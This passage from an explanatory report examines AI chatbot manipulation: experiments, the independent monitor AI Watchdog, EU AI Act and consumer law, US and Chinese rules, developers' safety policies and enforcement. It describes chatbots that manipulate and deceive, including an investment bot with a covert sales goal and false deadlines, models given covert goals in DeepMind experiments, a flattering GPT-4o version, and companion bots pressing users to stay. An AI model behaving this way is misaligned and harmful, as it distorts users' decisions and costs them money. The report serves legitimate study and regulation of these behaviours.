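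Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to expect only modest benefits from warnings. After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so only roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book changed their minds. The drop was just as large among readers who had seen sponsorship labels from the start, which suggests that they hadn't fully taken in the labels.

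People decided again straight away, so this did not test a waiting period. They also could not swap the book for a different one, so some may have felt steered but still preferred the book to a dollar. Still, the result suggests that a second chance has a modest effect once someone has settled on a choice and found reasons to like it. A delay before the choice, while the user is still comparing options, seems more promising.

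Delays also harm people when the deadline is real. An investor whose tax allowance expires tonight loses it if she has to wait until tomorrow. Someone who needs an emergency loan or a doctor's appointment could lose more. It would make sense to reserve long delays for choices that are expensive, hard to reverse and rarely urgent, and to let people cut them short by confirming the deadline with someone other than the seller.

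### Independent monitoring software

A company that profits from steering its users has little reason to warn them about it. AI Watchdog is therefore separate from the chatbot it monitors, and its designers imagine it as a third-party browser extension. A monitor like this could also remove manipulation, not just warn about it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier tool, Dark Pita, that explains the dark patterns on a page and lets users alter the page to remove them. Fifteen people tried it for two weeks, but its designers did not measure whether it improved anyone's decisions. Equivalent software for a chatbot would remove a false deadline or add missing alternatives before the user sees the reply.

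Every monitor has to read the conversation. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82% of people described chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A user worried about one company would be sharing the same conversations with a second. The researchers conclude that a monitor should run on the user's own device, but theirs sent each exchange to a model on a server they controlled. That model has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 35 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, far more memory than a phone has. A smaller model would fit but may make more mistakes, which wear out users' patience.

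A monitor's records would also show which tactics worked on whom, and a company could use them to pick its targets. The link that Poonsiriwong and colleagues found between trust in AI and compliance is too weak to identify individuals, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. But a record of someone's responses to hundreds of sales pitches would reveal much more about her than a questionnaire does.

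The monitor can also steer people. AI Watchdog changed what people chose without making them any more aware of dark patterns, which is worrying if someone other than the user controls the monitor. A hotel chain that ran a free monitor could have it flag praise for rival hotels and ignore praise for its own. Each warning might be accurate, but the choice of which replies to flag would be biased. Even an unbiased monitor can cause harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a wearable fact-checker helped people tell true claims from false ones when it was right, but turned them away from accurate information when it was wrong.

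Someone therefore has to audit the monitor, which should be easier than auditing a chatbot. An auditor can take a saved conversation, swap the names of the two hotels and run the monitor on both versions. If it warns about only one version, it is responding to the brand. The auditor can repeat this thousands of times without involving any users, but the results apply to real use only if the monitor behaves the same way there as in the test. This is easier to check with open software that runs on the user's device, because the auditor and the user can run the same copy.

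## What laws and developers' safety policies require to be shown

Some laws require a regulator to prove serious harm, or a real prospect of it, before it can punish a company for a manipulative chatbot. Others require proof only that the chatbot's design misleads people. Developers' safety policies set their own thresholds, which are usually much higher.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) divide each ban into elements, and a regulator has to establish all of them. The guidelines aren't binding, and authoritative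 interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The first condition in Article 5(1)(a) is that the system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The European Commission includes systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, even if no one intended it. It excludes incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. A technique can also count if people notice it but can't resist it, so a companion chatbot that openly begs a user to stay could still meet this condition.

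Second, the technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. This means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The law's baseline is therefore what they would have decided without the technique. The European Commission requires sufficient indication that the distortion is likely, not proof that it has already happened. An authority would normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets, but it can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

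Third, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and there must be a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm. The European Commission lists severity, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected among the relevant factors. Bruises and temporary discomfort generally don't count. The number of victims also matters, but the effect on each must still be significant, so a system that cheats ten million people out of two euros each would probably fall outside this ban.

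Under Article 5(1)(b), the regulator must show that the system exploited a vulnerability, instead of showing that it used a certain kind of technique. The vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the European Commission assumes that these people are already less able to protect themselves. Debt and temporary unemployment can qualify, but loneliness can't because anyone may be lonely. A system that exploits loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). One example in the guidelines is a game that studies each child's behaviour and sets unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The two-button experiments tested this kind of reward schedule.

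### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission treats persuasion as lawful if the system is open about its objectives, gives people relevant and accurate information, and lets them weigh it. Emotional appeals are allowed, and personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A service may analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but a system that secretly reads their moods to offer them higher prices at a weak moment is manipulating them.

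Consent can make a subliminal technique acceptable. The guidelines accept a language course that uses such techniques openly with learners who have freely chosen it. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking also falls outside the ban, because some stress and discomfort while quitting isn't significant harm and the benefits outweigh it.

The language-learning example is hard to object to because the learners agreed to the method. The case for the smoking example depends mainly on the result, and it would still count as manipulation under some of the philosophical tests. A product can therefore be manipulative and still be lawful under the AI Act, although another law may forbid it.

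### The case of a chatbot with an undisclosed commercial aim

Suppose a regulator investigates an investment chatbot whose operator has secretly instructed it to sell high-risk products. The secrecy makes it hard for the company to claim that the chatbot's persuasion was lawful. But a hidden motive may not be a prohibited technique by itself, so the regulator would want evidence of what the chatbot did to make sales.

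| Element | Evidence that could establish it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | The system prompt, the training rewards, and conversations with false deadlines or missing risks | The prompt may contain only a sales target, and people disagree about tactics |
| Distorted decisions | Purchases by customers randomly assigned to this chatbot or a neutral one | Good arguments may explain some of the difference |
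| Significant harm | The product's risks and fees at the time of sale, and customers' savings, debts and losses | Many losses may be small |
| Causal link | Trials that remove one technique and leave the rest of the conversation alike | The company may never have run them |
| Exploited vulnerability, for Article 5(1)(b) | Sales to people in debt or to older people, compared with other customers | The company may not record these traits |

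A randomised trial would be the best evidence of distortion. Suppose 20% of customers buy the fund after talking to the selling chatbot and 12% after talking to the neutral one. Apart from sampling error, at least 8 of every 20 people who bought from the selling chatbot wouldn't have bought from the neutral one, though nobody can tell which eight. That would be a serious obstacle for a customer suing over her own losses, but it matters less under Article 5, which is usually concerned with the likely effect on an average customer.

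However, the trial would not separate manipulation from persuasion. To do that, the regulator would need a third chatbot with the same sales target and facts but no false deadline. If it sold as much as the one with the deadline, the deadline would be a poor explanation for the extra sales. The DeepMind experiments suggest this could well happen, because prompting the model to use tactics often added little to the effect of giving it a covert goal.

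Harm may be the hardest element to prove. The European Commission gives clear examples of financial harm, such as a chatbot that sells fraudulent products and a system that persuades older people to put their savings into deceptive investment schemes. A lawful investment fund with high fees is a less clear case. If a customer puts in €1,000 and pays €20 a year more than she would elsewhere, the harm is probably not significant. If she puts in her entire pension and could lose half of it, the harm probably is significant. The company can't defend itself by showing that the fund doubled, because the ban also covers harm that was reasonably likely.

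The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows that one element can be met without the other. The persuasive chatbot changed many readers' choices, but getting a different e-book does not cause anyone significant harm.

### Rules that do not require significant harm

European consumer law is easier to apply to the selling chatbot. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken. According to the European Commission, authorities don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. The directive doesn't require significant harm. Hiding the commercial intent of a practice also counts as a misleading omission if that intent isn't clear from the context and the omission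 is likely to affect the decision. This describes the investment chatbot almost exactly, and the letting company's silence about heating costs would be a fairly ordinary misleading omission.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require harm either. It applies only to online platforms, so the EU's classification of ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't by itself bring ChatGPT under Article 25. It also doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act, as Fakti.bg's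 *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It can also act against unfair practices if it shows substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC also enforces a more specific law for subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

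The FTC relied on that law when it accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime subscriptions without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The case is good evidence that a rule about specific design features can have serious consequences. It is less informative about chatbots, because anyone can inspect a cancellation page, while most of the evidence about a chatbot is in private conversations.

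California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and requires specific precautions rather than banning manipulation in general. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. A plaintiff can check whether a chatbot showed the required notices, but a chatbot that showed them all could still use unpredictable rewards to manipulate users.

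China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026, but the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed manipulation much more directly than they do. The draft would have prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health and emotional traps that induce unreasonable decisions. It would also have barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. That last rule would be relatively easy to test with the simulated farewells that De Freitas and colleagues used, whereas a regulator would have a great deal of discretion over what counts as an "unreasonable decision".

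### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* explains that the proposal would keep the general rules on unfair practices and add specific ones on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that it would ban pre-ticked boxes and false claims about a product's availability or popularity, and would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of the proposal.

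Users would be able to turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament want these features off by default, and one argues that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves responsibility with the users whose choices the design is meant to undermine. Research on defaults supports them, since few people change a default setting and an off switch would protect only those who do.

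The proposal's effect on conversational systems is less clear. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that consumers would have clearer rights when AI agents buy things for them. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal can provide a high level of protection when AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

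### Manipulation in developers' safety policies

Fines come after a product has reached the public, but developers can set thresholds for deciding whether to release a model or what safeguards it needs first.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for such models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a single customer's purchase of a bad fund would not be relevant evidence. Evidence that a model is unusually persuasive over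 several turns of conversation would be relevant, even before anyone had misused the model.

Akbulut and colleagues say that both the AI Act and the code define manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. That description fits Article 5 well but the code less well, because developers working under the code have to assess what a model could do, including whether people could detect its influence.

Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe additional harm. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it concluded that the model had not reached this level.

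That assessment drew on experiments with people of the kind described earlier. Akbulut and colleagues later expanded on the results and added measures of propensity. Since such experiments can't ethically cause severe harm, someone has to judge how a shift in a rating or the use of a one-dollar bonus would translate into harm across a population. A finding that a model is below the threshold therefore depends partly on that judgement, and doesn't mean the model can't manipulate people.

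OpenAI made the opposite change in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to test models for severe risks. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

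There is a reasonable case for the removal, since much of the harm from persuasion is gradual and reversible, and a persuasion score doesn't distinguish a good teacher from a con man. But the substitutes leave a gap. Misuse investigations target customers who abuse a model, whereas the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched less than two weeks after the revision was flattering because of OpenAI's own training. The company's existing rule against flattery didn't prevent this. OpenAI has still committed to assessing harmful manipulation under the EU code, which it signed.

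### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have published a decision against an AI system under either of the AI Act's manipulation bans. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because enforcement has barely begun.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, as well as copyright and training data. The AI Office also oversees products that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities oversee most other products, so a fund company that built its chatbot on another developer's model would usually answer to its national regulator.

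Denmark's digital agency has finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, and telemarketing was among the sectors it examined, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for manipulation, but the AI Act also bans other practices, and an inspection may not find a violation.

Italy's data protection authority penalised the company behind Character.AI in July 2026. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes a case under data protection law, with complaints such as a privacy notice that was available only in English for more than a year. The authority did not have to decide whether the characters manipulated anyone. Regulators may often prefer such cases, because it is much easier to prove that a translation was missing than that a chatbot distorted someone's decision.

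Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and that the maximum fine is the same as for manipulation. The ban on intimate images, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), depends on whether the person consented and does not separately require significant harm. Legislators were evidently willing to omit that requirement where they thought the conduct was clear enough and always wrong.

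### Whether the law should require harm

The best argument for keeping a harm requirement is that manipulation is harder to define than a fake nude. Researchers can't reliably agree on which replies are manipulative. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover for "bypassing reason" would have little idea what to avoid, and might remove useful warnings and emotional support along with manipulative replies. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

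Freedom of speech is another reason to require serious harm. Political speeches and charity appeals often play on fear and guilt, and a government with the power to punish manipulative messages could use it against its critics. Requiring serious harm protects most of this speech, but the danger remains because a government may well regard losing an election as serious harm.

A harm test also offers limited certainty, because the AI Act doesn't define significant harm and the guidelines leave it to case-by-case judgement. A developer can check before launch whether its chatbot invents deadlines, but it can't easily predict whether a false deadline will lose some customer enough money to make the practice illegal.

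Harm also tends to appear late and in small amounts, and there are no losses to measure before a product's release. The Commission estimates that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie. Divided among roughly 450 million people, that is about €23 each, so most individual losses presumably fall far below what Article 5 treats as significant.

These arguments support different rules for different conduct. A law can ban invented deadlines, hidden commissions and obstructed cancellations without requiring proof of harm, because an inspector can check for each of them and honest businesses lose little by avoiding them. A very large fine for the vaguer offence of distorting someone's decisions seems hard to justify without evidence of serious harm or a real likelihood of it. For conduct in between, such as a chatbot becoming more possessive as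 a user becomes lonelier, a regulator could first require the company to run a randomised trial and hand over the results.
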